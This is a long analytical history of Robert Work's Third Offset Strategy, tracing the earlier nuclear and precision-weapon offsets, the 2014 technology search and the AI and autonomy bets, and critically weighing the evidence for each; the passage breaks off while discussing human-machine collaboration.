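# Robert Work's Third Offset Strategy: Origins, Rationale and Technology Bets

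## Robert Work, the Defense Innovation Initiative and the two earlier offsets

The Third Offset was a US Defense Department effort to regain a conventional (non-nuclear) military edge over China and Russia. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, led it from 2014 to 2017. The name came from his argument that the United States had twice before used technology to make up for a larger opponent's strengths, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then, from the 1970s, with conventional weapons accurate enough to replace nuclear ones for some purposes. He thought that artificial intelligence, and machines able to act without step-by-step human control, could do it a third time.

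Work was an artilleryman who served 27 years in the Marine Corps and retired as a colonel in 2001. He then spent most of a decade as an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank with a strong interest in military technology. He became Under Secretary of the Navy under President Obama in 2009, left in 2013 to run another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary from 1 May 2014 to 14 July 2017. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) describe his career in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, which the RAND Corporation produced for the Pentagon's history office, largely from interviews with the people involved. Brookings (2016) introduced Work to an audience as the father of the Third Offset, but he was wary of the credit. He said at a forum in November 2015 that if people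 remembered it as "Bob Work's Third Offset Strategy" it would have failed (Department of Defense transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*).

### What Work meant by an offset

An offset strategy uses superior technology and new ways of fighting to make up for an opponent's strengths, instead of matching its forces one for one. Work gave his fullest account of the idea in an address to CNAS on 14 December 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (Work, 2015). He tied it to conventional deterrence by denial, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that non-nuclear forces would make it fail. This differs from a threat to punish, because an attacker who expects punishment may still expect to take the ground first.

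Denial in Work's sense requires the defender to have better technology, to have units and doctrine that turn it into an advantage in the field, and to demonstrate the result, because a capability cannot deter an opponent who has never heard of it. To meet the second requirement, the defender needs an operational concept, which is a worked-out way of using forces and equipment together to solve a military problem. Work often repeated that technology is never the final answer, so it is fair to judge his strategy by that standard.

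Work also spoke regularly of guided munitions and battle networks. A guided munition is a bomb, shell or missile that corrects its course toward the target. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, used the term for weapons that home on a target or an aim-point after launch. A battle network is a linked set of sensors, command posts and weapons used to find a target, decide what to do about it and strike it.

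### From a think-tank report to a Pentagon programme

On 22 January 2014, a few months before Work returned to the Pentagon, CNAS published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, which he had written with Shawn Brimley, CNAS's director of studies. Work and Brimley (2014) expected guided munitions and battle networks to spread widely, to states and to armed groups, and unmanned and autonomous systems to take over central roles in war. The title echoes a series of "20XX" wargames that CSBA and the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house long-range think tank, ran in the late 1990s against an imaginary rival modelled on a rising China.

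One passage in the report explains why the spread of guided weapons worried them so much. Brimley (2014) quoted it in *The Third Offset Strategy*, his testimony to Congress that December. It claimed that a smaller force with guided weapons might defeat a much larger one without them. If that is right, the smaller force keeps its advantage only until the larger one gets guided weapons too. CNAS later described the report as the intellectual foundation of the Third Offset.

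Work took the word "offset" from a recorded talk by Paul Kaminski, who had worked for William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief in the late 1970s, and had played a leading part in developing stealth aircraft. In the talk, posted online the day CNAS released its report, Kaminski described an "offset strategy" that the United States had used twice, though he did not number the two offsets. Work watched the video, talked to Kaminski, and found in it what he called the narrative "hook" for ideas he already held, according to Gentile and colleagues, who interviewed him. He then sought out Perry and Andrew Marshall, the long-serving head of the Office of Net Assessment.

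Work was most drawn to the second of Kaminski's two cases. According to Greg Grant, one of his aides, Work saw a close parallel between the 1970s, when the US military came out of Vietnam having missed a generation of modernisation, and 2014, when it was coming out of Iraq and Afghanistan. He also learned from Perry's example that senior leaders had to drive the change and aim it at a specific military problem, and that they should start with small successes instead of ordering the services to drop their existing programmes.

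Work put his case to Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel in a classified briefing. On 15 November 2014 Hagel signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative, the department-wide programme that housed the Third Offset, and announced it the same day in a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. He said he expected the initiative to grow into a third offset strategy. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches 'Offset Strategy'* (2014) reported that he named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing, including 3-D printing. The list does not mention artificial intelligence by name. Hagel put Work in charge of the initiative, with a senior panel to oversee it. The initiative also included a new search for technologies, under a name borrowed from the 1970s.

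Even supporters of the project were somewhat cautious. Two days later, FitzGerald and Brimley (2014) wrote in *The New DOD Offset Strategy* that it might prove to be no more than material for talking points. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative* quoted Hagel as expecting its effect on the budget to grow only as the programme matured. Work came to regret the name "Third Offset", and told the RAND historians that "Defense Innovation Initiative" might have provoked less resistance inside the Pentagon.

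### The first offset: nuclear weapons for divisions

Work described the first offset at a CNAS forum on 28 January 2015, where he spoke alongside General Jean-Paul Palomeros, a senior NATO commander. His account, transcribed in Work and Palomeros (2015), *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, begins with Dwight Eisenhower becoming president in 1953. Eisenhower estimated that the United States and its NATO allies would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. Western Europe was still rebuilding after the war, and Eisenhower wanted a defence budget that the country could sustain for decades. He ordered a review, which produced the New Look, a policy of keeping fewer soldiers and relying on the nuclear arsenal, where the United States had a long lead.

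In his December speech, Work emphasized battlefield nuclear weapons, small weapons meant for use against advancing troops. His example was the Davy Crockett, a munition the size of a football that the Army planned to give to battalion commanders. This emphasis suits his argument because a weapon that destroys the attacking army is a weapon of denial. But the New Look was not mainly a strategy of denial. Its founding document, which Gentile and colleagues quote, relied on the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" with strategic as well as battlefield weapons. Because that is a threat of punishment, the first offset only partly fits Work's own definition.

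The policy had a weakness that grew with the Soviet arsenal. Suppose NATO used a small nuclear weapon to stop a tank column. The Soviet Union could answer with a larger one, and each side would then have reason to go a step further, up to an exchange that destroyed American cities. Once the Soviet Union could reliably do that, an American president had strong reasons not to take the first step, and Soviet leaders knew it. Work dated this loss of credibility to the 1970s, when in his account the Soviet Union reached strategic nuclear parity, roughly an equal ability to devastate the other side. (The RAND historians note that analysts still argue about how complete that parity was.)

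The doubts were much older. In January 1955 the Navy's chief, Admiral Robert Carney, told the National Security Council that it would be unsound to tailor all US forces to a single concept of warfare. The Army reorganised its divisions for a nuclear battlefield, found the new "Pentomic" structure hard to command and too dependent on equipment that did not yet exist, and gave it up by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned against the New Look and, as president, replaced it with Flexible Response, which gave him options short of nuclear war. Work told the January forum that the first offset had endured for decades. NATO did keep relying on nuclear weapons for that long, but informed people were disputing the strategy within two years of its adoption.

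### The second offset: accuracy for nuclear yield

Soviet planners meanwhile adapted to the nuclear threat, as Work explained in his December speech. They arranged their forces in echelons, successive waves aimed at a single point in NATO's line. They could accept losing the first wave and even the second, so long as a later one broke through and got mobile units deep into NATO's rear. They reckoned that NATO would hesitate to use nuclear weapons at all once Soviet troops were among its own forces and towns.

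In the summer of 1973 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, now DARPA, began the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program (LRRDPP) to find a better answer. People from industry led its panels, and the study took about 18 months. Work summarized the outcome as two options. The first was to make nuclear weapons more usable, with very small warheads, neutron bombs, or high-altitude bursts that would disable electronics. The country's leaders rejected it because every version still led toward nuclear escalation. The second was to build conventional weapons with "near-zero miss", accurate enough that a modest explosive charge would be enough.

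The October War of 1973 between Israel and its Arab neighbours began after the LRRDPP had started, so it could not have prompted the study, but it made the problem look worse. The defence scholar Robert Tomes writes in *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, published by War on the Rocks, that the two sides lost more armour and artillery than the US Army had in Europe. Cheap guided missiles that a soldier could carry had destroyed tanks, and Soviet-made air defences had been highly effective against aircraft. Planners also worried, he writes, that a front-line NATO battalion might face as many as 120 advancing tanks within thirty minutes.

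Against numbers like that, accuracy can make up for a defender's large shortage of guns, as a small calculation shows. If each shot has a chance *p* of hitting, and the shots are independent, the chance of at least one hit in *n* shots is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hit chances used here are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon. At 5% a shot, a gunner needs 45 shots for a 90% chance of at least one hit. At 80% he needs 2, which give him a 96% chance. Giving each of the 120 tanks at least a 90% chance of being hit therefore takes 5,400 shots at 5% and 240 at 80%. Over half an hour, that is 180 shots a minute against 8.

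The formula also assumes that the gunner knows where the tank is. If his sensors find only half of the targets, he will hit at most half of them, no matter how many rounds he fires or how accurate they are. This is why the 1970s planners wanted radars, computers and data links as well as better missiles, and why Work always spoke of battle networks and guided munitions together. Perry told Congress in 1978 that the aim was to see every important target on the battlefield, hit every target that could be seen, and destroy every target that could be hit. Marshall thought that trying to keep up would also strain the Soviet economy.

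### Assault Breaker

DARPA tried to combine the pieces in a programme called Assault Breaker. Work used it as the turning point of his story, but he gave two dates for it. In January 2015 he said the successful demonstration took place in 1982 at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. That December he spoke of a big demonstration in 1977.

The first date is right. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a study for DARPA based on interviews with many of the participants, found that a focused programme began only in May 1978, when the agency's director, Robert Fossum, agreed to fund it. The final tests took place in late 1982. Tomes's article dates a successful demonstration to late 1981. That date may refer to an earlier stage of testing, or it may come from the original timetable, since Fossum had told Congress to expect completion that year.

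In this concept, an aircraft flying well behind the front would detect moving armour with a radar called Pave Mover. A ground centre would combine the radar data with other intelligence and choose a target. A missile would then fly toward the area on inertial guidance, receive a course correction from the aircraft on the way, and release submunitions over the target. Each submunition would search for a tank by itself. One type carried an infrared seeker and flew into the tank; another, called Skeet, fired a penetrating slug at it from above.

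DARPA demonstrated much less than that in 1982. A ground radar replaced the airborne one, and several tests failed. In the last test, five infrared-guided submunitions each scored a direct hit on a different tank, but the tanks were parked. Skeet hit nothing in the final series. Van Atta and colleagues report general agreement that the programme had proved its main technical features, which seems fair for the components. Nobody knew whether the whole system would have worked against moving columns, under jamming and fire. Fossum himself had worried that the system was "fragile" because it linked so many parts untested in combat.

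The services also never fielded it as one system. It would have made the Army depend on Air Force aircraft for its targets, and it competed for money with the tanks and fighters that the services preferred. In 1984 the Army and Air Force chiefs of staff divided the work. The Army would get a ballistic missile, the Air Force would get a cruise missile, and they would share a radar aircraft, JSTARS, which grew out of Pave Mover. The equipment took a decade or more to arrive after the demonstration, which had come quickly.

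### Doctrine, Moscow's reaction and the Gulf War

In 1982 the Army published AirLand Battle, the doctrine that accompanied these weapons. It called for striking the later waves of Soviet forces behind the front with aircraft and long-range weapons while ground troops manoeuvred against the first wave. NATO adopted a related plan, Follow-On Forces Attack, in November 1984, and its planners worked out how to hit units one, two or three days' march from the fighting.

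Work told the January forum that the Army and Air Force picked up Assault Breaker and began to talk about AirLand Battle. The sequence was probably less simple, since the doctrine came out in the same year as the last White Sands tests and its writers can hardly have waited for the results. Gentile and colleagues add that future or hypothetical technology was never central to the doctrine. It used sensors and precision weapons that already worked, which makes it an awkward precedent for a strategy that was to rely on artificial intelligence still in development.

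The best evidence that the second offset deterred anyone comes from the Soviet side. Work says that by 1984 the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, had concluded that networks of sensors and accurate conventional weapons, which the Soviets called reconnaissance-strike complexes, could be as destructive as tactical nuclear weapons. *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study released by the Pentagon, cites Ogarkov's article in the army newspaper *Red Star* of 9 May 1984. Tomes writes that Ogarkov recommended a pause in Soviet arms purchases. The demonstration against five parked tanks, along with everything else the Americans were building, thus impressed the Soviet command as intended, which supports Work's third requirement rather well. It does not show that Soviet leaders had been planning to attack, or that they gave up a plan because of the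 new weapons. Work's claim that these weapons "unquestionably" helped to end the Cold War goes well beyond the evidence he offered.

The first large combat test came in 1991, against Iraq. A US-led coalition beat what was then the world's fourth-largest army within six weeks and with very few losses. Two JSTARS aircraft, still in development, flew 49 combat sorties. During the battle for the town of Khafji, one of them spotted about 80 Iraqi vehicles heading to join the fight, and other aircraft stopped them. This was the Assault Breaker idea, with aircraft in place of the missile. Work said that the war had reduced Iraq's Soviet-style armoured formations to little more than an array of targets, and that the rest of the world noticed.

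### How much of this history holds up

"We've done this twice before," Work told his audience in December 2015. "We know it works." Neither half of that is safe.

Gentile and colleagues call the labels "first offset" and "second offset" "ahistorical". Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a first offset. The second label has more historical basis, because Harold Brown, the secretary of defense who oversaw that effort, wrote in 1981 of using technology to help "offset" an adversary's numbers without matching him tank for tank. Hagel borrowed the phrase for his 2014 speech. But Work and his colleagues numbered the two episodes and made them into a series with a third to come.

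The Warsaw Pact never invaded Western Europe, so neither offset faced the attack it was meant to stop. The offsets may have deterred a Soviet attack, but it is also possible that Soviet leaders never meant to launch one, or that the fear of nuclear war was enough to deter them without guided munitions. The historical record does not show which explanation is correct.

The Gulf War is therefore the main evidence that the second offset worked, and scholars have argued ever since about what it shows. Perry wrote soon afterwards that the offset had produced a revolutionary advance, and Admiral Bill Owens, later vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the weapons of the 1970s and 1980s had made victory "inevitable". Later studies gave more credit to the weakness of the Iraqi army and to the coalition's unity, leadership and logistics. Several analysts, among them Stephen Biddle, Andrew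 Bacevich and Keith Shimko, questioned whether a win over so weak an opponent could validate weapons designed for a war with the Soviet Union. Work gave another reason for caution when he told the Reagan forum that only a small part of the US force in 1991 could fire guided munitions. This could mean that a few such weapons can do a great deal, or that other factors won the war. The one-sided fighting gives the first reading some support, but it tells us little about how the weapons would perform against an opponent who can shoot back with the same accuracy.

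Work's colleagues answered these objections by pointing to the story's purpose. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former principal deputy director of national intelligence, told the RAND historians in 2019 that Work had wanted to inspire people and give them permission "to think outside the lines", and that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped. The historians largely agree, calling its accuracy beside the point and comparing the narrative to the regimental histories that armies use to build cohesion. This is a persuasive account of how to change a large bureaucracy, and Work did change it to some extent. But it does not justify the strategy, because he offered the two precedents as evidence that a third offset would succeed, and the same historians concede that the strategy's founding assumptions rest on a version of history that nobody can prove.

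Work expected the third offset to differ in part from the first two. At the January 2015 forum, he pointed out that planners in the 1950s and 1970s had faced one known adversary and could pick a technology that would give them a lasting lead over it. He said the United States now faced several competitors that required different responses, and it would have to keep renewing any lead it gained.

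## Why Work thought the US edge was eroding, and how technologies were chosen

Work's case for a third offset depended on his claim that the United States' period as the only great military power was ending after about 25 years. In his December 2015 address, he dated the start of this period to May 1989, when President George H. W. Bush said that containing the Soviet Union would no longer guide defence planning. He dated its end to China's first work on artificial islands in the South China Sea in December 2013 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014.

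Work used the political scientist John Mearsheimer's definition of a great power, which is a state that can put up a serious fight against the dominant power in an all-out conventional war and has nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. He thought that Russia and China either met this test or soon would. The test does not depend on a state's wealth, popularity or intentions, which suited Work because he was building a defence programme and wanted to plan for what an opponent could do.

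### Guided-munitions parity

Work blamed the shrinking lead partly on Russian and Chinese spending and partly on American distraction. Both countries were spending to reach what he called rough guided-munitions parity, meaning that an opponent can strike as far, as accurately and in as great numbers as the United States. Meanwhile, the US military had spent 14 years fighting in the Middle East, and its programmes had been slow to adapt. Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and the Islamic State could also get guided munitions. Andrew Marshall had predicted in 1993 that adversaries would one day reach parity.

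Work told the January 2015 forum (transcribed in Work and Palomeros) that China's defence budget had grown by double digits in nearly every year of the past decade. Between fiscal years 2012 and 2015, the Pentagon cut $790 billion from its planned spending. He also complained that some competitors let the United States do the research and then stole it. Gentile and colleagues describe a case that added to this suspicion. In 2009, intruders linked to China reportedly copied several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter from contractors' networks. Two years later, photographs showed that the cockpit of China's new J-20 stealth fighter was unusually similar to that of the American F-22.

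Parity matters because a missile defence can fail abruptly once the attacker has more missiles than the defender has interceptors. Suppose a hypothetical base has 40 single-use interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If 20 missiles arrive, the defenders can fire two interceptors at each, and on average fewer than one missile gets through (20 × 0.2² = 0.8). If 60 arrive, the defenders can engage only 40, and about 28 get through (60 − 40 × 0.8). Tripling the number of missiles therefore increases the number that get through 35-fold. Even with perfect interceptors, 20 would get through. US forces had usually fired the larger salvo since 1991, but under parity their own airfields, ports and ships would face such attacks.

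By the same arithmetic, the side that shoots first gains an advantage. If the defender destroys half of the 60 missiles before launch, only about four of the remaining 30 get past the 40 interceptors. In the interview *China's Competitive Strategy*, Work (2019) said that guided-munitions warfare favours the offence and creates "very high incentives for preemption". He added that China consistently tries to build weapons that outrange American ones, so that its forces can concentrate fire on part of a US force before that force can fire back. This is a problem for a strategy of deterrence, because two well-armed sides may be less safe when each gains by striking first.

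Cost is a further difficulty. In the example, the defender needs 1.25 extra interceptors to cancel each extra missile, so an interceptor must cost less than 80% as much as a missile for him to spend less than the attacker. Work was looking for cheaper defences. In a September 2015 speech to the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported by Defense News, he named lasers and other directed-energy weapons, electromagnetic railguns, very fast shells fired from ordinary guns, and non-explosive ways of stopping a missile before launch.

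### The three operational problems

US conventional deterrence assumes that American forces can cross an ocean in overwhelming strength. Work thought that an offset strategy should start from the hardest military problems, and he named three that put this assumption in doubt:

- breaking into a theatre of war against an opponent whose long-range missile strikes match American ones in range, accuracy and density;
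- fighting inside the theatre against conventional weapons as advanced as one's own;
- doing both under intense cyber and electronic attack, which includes jamming radios, radars and satellite navigation.

The first two correspond to the halves of anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the Pentagon's term for weapons and sensors meant to keep an outside force from entering a region, or from operating freely once inside. Definitions of the two halves vary. CSBA's *Why China Should Fear the US Military's Third Offset Strategy* quotes definitions in which anti-access threatens fixed land bases in the theatre and area denial restricts naval forces. Work also applied area denial to land warfare.

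He cited two examples of the long-range threat: Russia's missile strikes in Syria from surface ships, submarines, and strategic and medium-range bombers, and large exercises by China's missile corps. He relied on eastern Ukraine for the other two problems. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that concentrated artillery hit them within minutes of transmitting by radio. Russian units found targets with small drones, backed by more capable reconnaissance aircraft and sensors. They also jammed satellite navigation, which brought down Ukrainian drones, and the fuses of artillery shells, so the shells failed to explode.

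The Ukrainian reports, though second-hand, are good evidence that Russia had a working battle network. They are weaker evidence about its guided munitions, because much of what hit the Ukrainians, such as cluster munitions and thermobaric (fuel-air) warheads, affects a wide area and so does not need great accuracy. The strikes in Syria showed that Russia could launch long-range missiles from many kinds of ship and aircraft. Neither case showed that Russia could fire them in the same numbers as the United States, which Work's own idea of parity requires.

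Shawn Brimley, Work's co-author from CNAS, asked him after the December address how infantry would cover the last hundred yards against guided weapons. Work admitted that the Pentagon had studied this much less than how to break into a theatre. Troops would have to spread out to avoid being destroyed, but come together to have an effect. He recalled that the Army's Pentomic divisions had failed to solve this problem in the 1950s.

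### Why any new lead would be short

Work thought no single decisive technology would solve all these problems. He wanted a rolling plan because any new lead would be short-lived. Some technologies would be ready for the current five-year budget plan, others would be for use in the 2020s, and research might pay off in the 2030s. The US also faced several competitors, so the answer in the Pacific might differ from the one in Europe, where Russia had also used ambiguous methods, as in Crimea.

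In January 2015, Work listed three differences from the Cold War. The most troublesome was that the key technologies now came from commercial firms. Nuclear weapons had come out of military laboratories, and Work said that American planners in 1975 knew the Soviet Union could not follow them into advanced information technology. But robotics, big data and 3-D printing were on sale to everyone. He therefore compared the period to the years between the world wars, when radar, sonar, radio, aircraft, submarines and armoured vehicles were developing at the same time, and the advantage went to whoever combined them best. His examples were the Germans, who combined tanks, radios and aircraft in blitzkrieg, and Hugh Dowding, the air chief marshal who prepared Britain's air defences before the war.

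Work accepted that others would copy whatever the United States did. He was content to have "fast followers" so long as the United States was a "fast leader". That meant shortening development times, experimenting frequently, and concealing some capabilities while revealing others to deter adversaries. Asked whether any advantage would last, he said he had great confidence in American service members but would not promise that even the advantage they provided would endure.

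The interwar comparison fits the technology well but gives the strategy less support. Germany was ahead in 1940 but had lost the war by 1945, to opponents who learned from its methods and could outproduce it. Moving first gives a country a temporary lead, and how much that lead is worth depends on the size of the country following it.

### The search for technologies

The Pentagon started its new search for technologies, the 2014 LRRDPP, shortly before Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative. The programme began with a memo of 29 October from the acquisition chief, Frank Kendall, according to ScienceBlog's *U.S. Defense Dep't*. It took its name and purpose from the 1973 programme, and Stephen Welby, a senior engineering official, led it.

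On 3 December the Pentagon began taking ideas from the public. Its *Long Range Research and Development Plan (LRRDP) Request for Information* invited companies and universities, including those that did not normally work with the military, to submit papers of up to ten pages. Contributors had to describe a military opportunity, the technology behind it and how forces would use it. Each idea had to be ready for formal development within five to ten years, to give a significant advantage over a "peer or near-peer competitor" between 2025 and 2030. It could be a mature technology put to a new use, an emerging one that might mature quickly, or a civilian one adapted for war. The request named four areas (space, undersea warfare, air dominance and strike, and air and missile defence), plus a fifth for everything else.

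Only government employees sat on the five working groups that reviewed the replies. Industry had led the panels in the 1970s, but newer acquisition rules prohibited that, and Work said it would give the firms involved an unfair advantage. Welby told reporters that no new technology was likely to repeat the "40-year run" of those from the 1970s programme, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon casts wide net to build its next long-range technology strategy*. He also said the department should be a fast follower of commercial technology. This is compatible with Work's wish to be a fast leader if the Pentagon adopts what industry invents and does so before other militaries.

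Defense Industry Daily's *Pentagon Releases Request for Information to Support Its Latest Offset Strategy* criticised the request as vague, noted that it seemed to give land and cyber warfare lower priority, and doubted that firms outside the defence industry would find it or bother to reply in substance. The Department of Defense's web page *The Defense Innovation Initiative (DII)* later reported "a large number of responses", but it gave no figure and did not say how many came from such firms, so that doubt remains.

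Much of the rest is secret. The Pentagon offered a separate route for classified submissions, and Federal News Network reported that at least some of the final plan was likely to remain secret. Gentile and colleagues, writing for the Pentagon's history office, still could not describe the work in detail in 2021. Work did release one finding in his London speech, which was that large units were too vulnerable to guided munitions and would have to break up into smaller ones that could still fight together.

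Work also drew on the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. Its summer study on autonomy, published in June 2016 but already familiar to him in 2015, concluded that machines able to choose and carry out actions within set limits could ease many of the military's operational problems. It recommended closer contact with researchers outside the usual defence circle. Gentile and colleagues write that the study convinced Work that autonomy would be a key part of any offset, because it could give US forces more range and let them disperse. Work said board members believed that artificial intelligence and autonomy had reached an inflection point, but he acknowledged that nobody could prove it scientifically.

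The Strategic Portfolio Review started from the existing defence programme and looked for missing capabilities. The Pentagon's office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation ran these reviews, and Work pushed it to concentrate on weapons and A2/AD. He turned down its proposal for a study of suicide among service members, according to Elaine Simmons, then its deputy director. Her staff looked for ways to connect sensors in one service to weapons in another. She explained that the Army might prefer to find its own targets, but against A2/AD it could not get its sensors close enough. Another idea was to create no-man's-lands by keeping the enemy out of areas that US forces could not enter themselves. The reviews were meant to end in clear choices about what to buy.

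Work compared these efforts, along with studies of DARPA's projects and of threats to US satellites, and saw "remarkable consistency". The recurring theme was people working with machines, both in making decisions and in combat. That led him to the five technologies he presented in December 2015.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Work had already favoured unmanned and autonomous systems in his 2014 report with Brimley, and the reviews he then relied on reached much the same view. Outsiders also cannot check which alternatives the classified reviews rejected. Work did call his conclusion a hypothesis and said the next step was to test it.

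### Objections to the diagnosis

Much of the resistance inside the government concerned what to call China. Work told the RAND historians that the Obama White House would not accept language describing it as a potential adversary. In 2016 the National Security Council ordered Pentagon leaders to stop using the phrase "great power competition", according to four officials cited in Navy Times' *White House tells the Pentagon to quit talking about competition with China*. The administration thought the phrase oversimplified a relationship that also included cooperation on climate and health, and made conflict sound inevitable. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings agreed with the White House, but Bryan McGrath, a retired destroyer captain, said the public needed a plain statement of the problem. Defense Secretary Ash Carter and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both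 said yes when asked at a Senate hearing whether the country was in a great power competition with China.

This disagreement did little to weaken Work's military claim, which was based on capabilities. Stephanie O'Sullivan recalled that US intelligence agencies could see Chinese capabilities growing by 2014 but did not agree on what China meant to do with them. The disagreement over Russia was deeper, since Obama regarded it as a declining power whose aggression reflected weakness. Work also thought Russia's long-term prospects were poor and called China the more enduring challenge. The RAND historians took no position on whether either country had reached parity.

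Within days of Hagel's speech, Carafano (2014) called the plan a "fairy dust" strategy in *The Third Offset*. Carafano was vice president for national security at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He agreed that US military strength was declining, but he blamed shrinking budgets and wanted a larger investment programme. He argued that decisive technology cannot be produced on demand, and that militaries that bet on it tend to field it too early, with delays and cost overruns. He also warned that a strategy built around one strength has a single point of failure.

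RAND's commentary *Advice for Defense Innovators* (2015) said the need for an offset was clear to anyone who studied potential adversaries, and the Heritage Foundation (2017) itself later published the view that America's technological advantage was eroding. The request for ideas partly addressed Carafano's complaint about imaginary technology, since it excluded anything that could not enter development within a decade. When Brimley put a similar criticism to Work, that he was placing technology ahead of people and readiness, Work replied that technology could not be separated from the units that used it.

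Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, doubted that artificial intelligence and autonomy would give the United States a lasting comparative advantage. Work had conceded that the technology would be available to everybody. His case therefore depended on Americans organising around it faster, which a survey of technologies could not establish.

### China's offset and its present strength

In June 2019 Work and his former aide Greg Grant published *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* with CNAS, arguing that China had been running its own offset strategy against American technological superiority. Sonne (2019), in *U.S. military risks falling victim to China's effort to gain technology edge*, summarised that strategy as a five-pronged effort to end US superiority and eventually surpass the United States. The study somewhat redefined the Third Offset. Work and Grant now presented it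 as a way to disrupt China's offset, as a review in The Diplomat, *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019), noted. They also stressed that no earlier US competitor had an economy as large and sophisticated as China's, which makes it much harder for the US to remain a fast leader. Because Work was defending his own programme, the study is better read as a development of his argument than as independent support for it.

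Later official assessments support Work's view of the direction of change. In December 2025 the Pentagon released its annual report to Congress on Chinese forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The report describes a "large and growing arsenal" that includes conventional long-range strike, cyber and space weapons, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2025). During 2024 China rehearsed parts of a possible Taiwan campaign, including strikes on US forces in the Pacific and blocking access to ports, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). However, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that China's nuclear stockpile had stayed in the low 600s, with slower warhead production, and that the report put less emphasis on the Chinese challenge than recent editions had.

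These findings closely match the A2/AD problem Work described, but they do not establish parity, which would require comparing ranges, accuracy and numbers on both sides. They also do not show how well China would use its capabilities. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) highlights the widespread removal of Chinese generals and admirals and the sinking of a naval vessel at its pier. Work held that technology gives an advantage only to a force organised to exploit it, which applies to China's missiles too.

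## The five bets on artificial intelligence and autonomy

When Hagel launched the strategy, he wanted a combination of new technologies rather than a single one, Breaking Defense (2014) reported. When Work and Palomeros spoke to CNAS two months later, Work said there were no "silver bullet" solutions, preferred the plural "offset strategies", and listed investments ranging from unmanned submarines and sea mines to railguns and lasers. By December 2015 he had narrowed the search to five "building blocks", all of which relied on artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy.

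Work sometimes played down his own list. In Brussels in April 2016, he called AI and autonomy the "technological sauce" of the effort (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*). That September he told an Air Force audience that it "drives me crazy" to hear people say the strategy was about AI and autonomy, according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016). He meant that new organisations and operational concepts mattered more. In December, in a discussion transcribed in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he said "we don't know the destination" and allowed that the biosciences might turn out to be bigger. Gentile and colleagues found that the strategy's leaders held contradictory views on the question. Staying neutral about technology protected the strategy from a bad guess, but it also made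 the strategy impossible to test, since any useful invention would count as a success, whereas the five building blocks are specific enough to check.

To show where technology was heading, Work quoted a Bank of America Merrill Lynch forecast that smart machines and robots would perform 45% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10%. Nobody keeps an official count of tasks, so the forecast can't be checked exactly. The International Federation of Robotics does count industrial robots, and it found 162 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2023, up from 74 in 2016. That number slightly more than doubled in seven years, while the forecast was for the share of tasks to grow 4.5 times within ten. Robot counts leave out software, and a newer robot may do more than an older one, but the forecast was probably much too high. Work had used it to argue that early adopters would gain an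 advantage and laggards would lose ground, in war as in business. If automation is arriving later than forecast, his case for urgency is weaker, but his case for the technology is less affected.

### Machines that learn

The first building block was learning systems, which improve by finding patterns in large amounts of data. In intelligence work, the machine would search the data and flag anything unusual for human analysts to judge. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already had such a programme for satellite data, called Coherence Out of Chaos. Work also hoped for early warning of "little green men", the Russian soldiers without insignia who had seized Crimea. He said AI specialists were "absolutely convinced" that learning machines could provide it.

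Work gave his best illustration in the Brussels speech. A Silicon Valley company had run an algorithm over millions of social media posts to investigate the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. It assembled a picture of the airliner taking off, a dated photograph of a Russian missile launcher near the site, a trail rising from the same spot, and two pictures of that launcher leaving and crossing into Russia. This is impressive detective work, but warning of an attack is harder, because the investigators already knew what had happened, where and when. A warning system has to pick out the launcher before anyone knows it matters, from among many that will never fire at an airliner.

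Work also wanted learning systems that could act within limits set beforehand by people when events moved too fast for a human to respond. He pointed to Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. He thought cyber defence needed the same speed.

His other examples were two DARPA projects in electronic warfare, ARC and BLADE. When a US jamming aircraft picked up an unfamiliar signal, the crew had to report it after landing, and specialists then took time to devise a response. DARPA wanted software that could devise one during the same mission. The Navy later funded similar software for its EA-18G jamming aircraft, though there is little public evidence of how it performs against a real opponent.

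### Chess and the human partner

In human-machine collaboration, the second building block, the machine calculates or displays information and the person decides. Work's hardware example was the F-35 pilot's helmet, whose visor shows information gathered from all around the aircraft. Early versions had jitter, lag and a green glow that bothered pilots landing on carriers at night. The makers fixed much of this, and the helmet is now standard across a fleet of more than a thousand aircraft.

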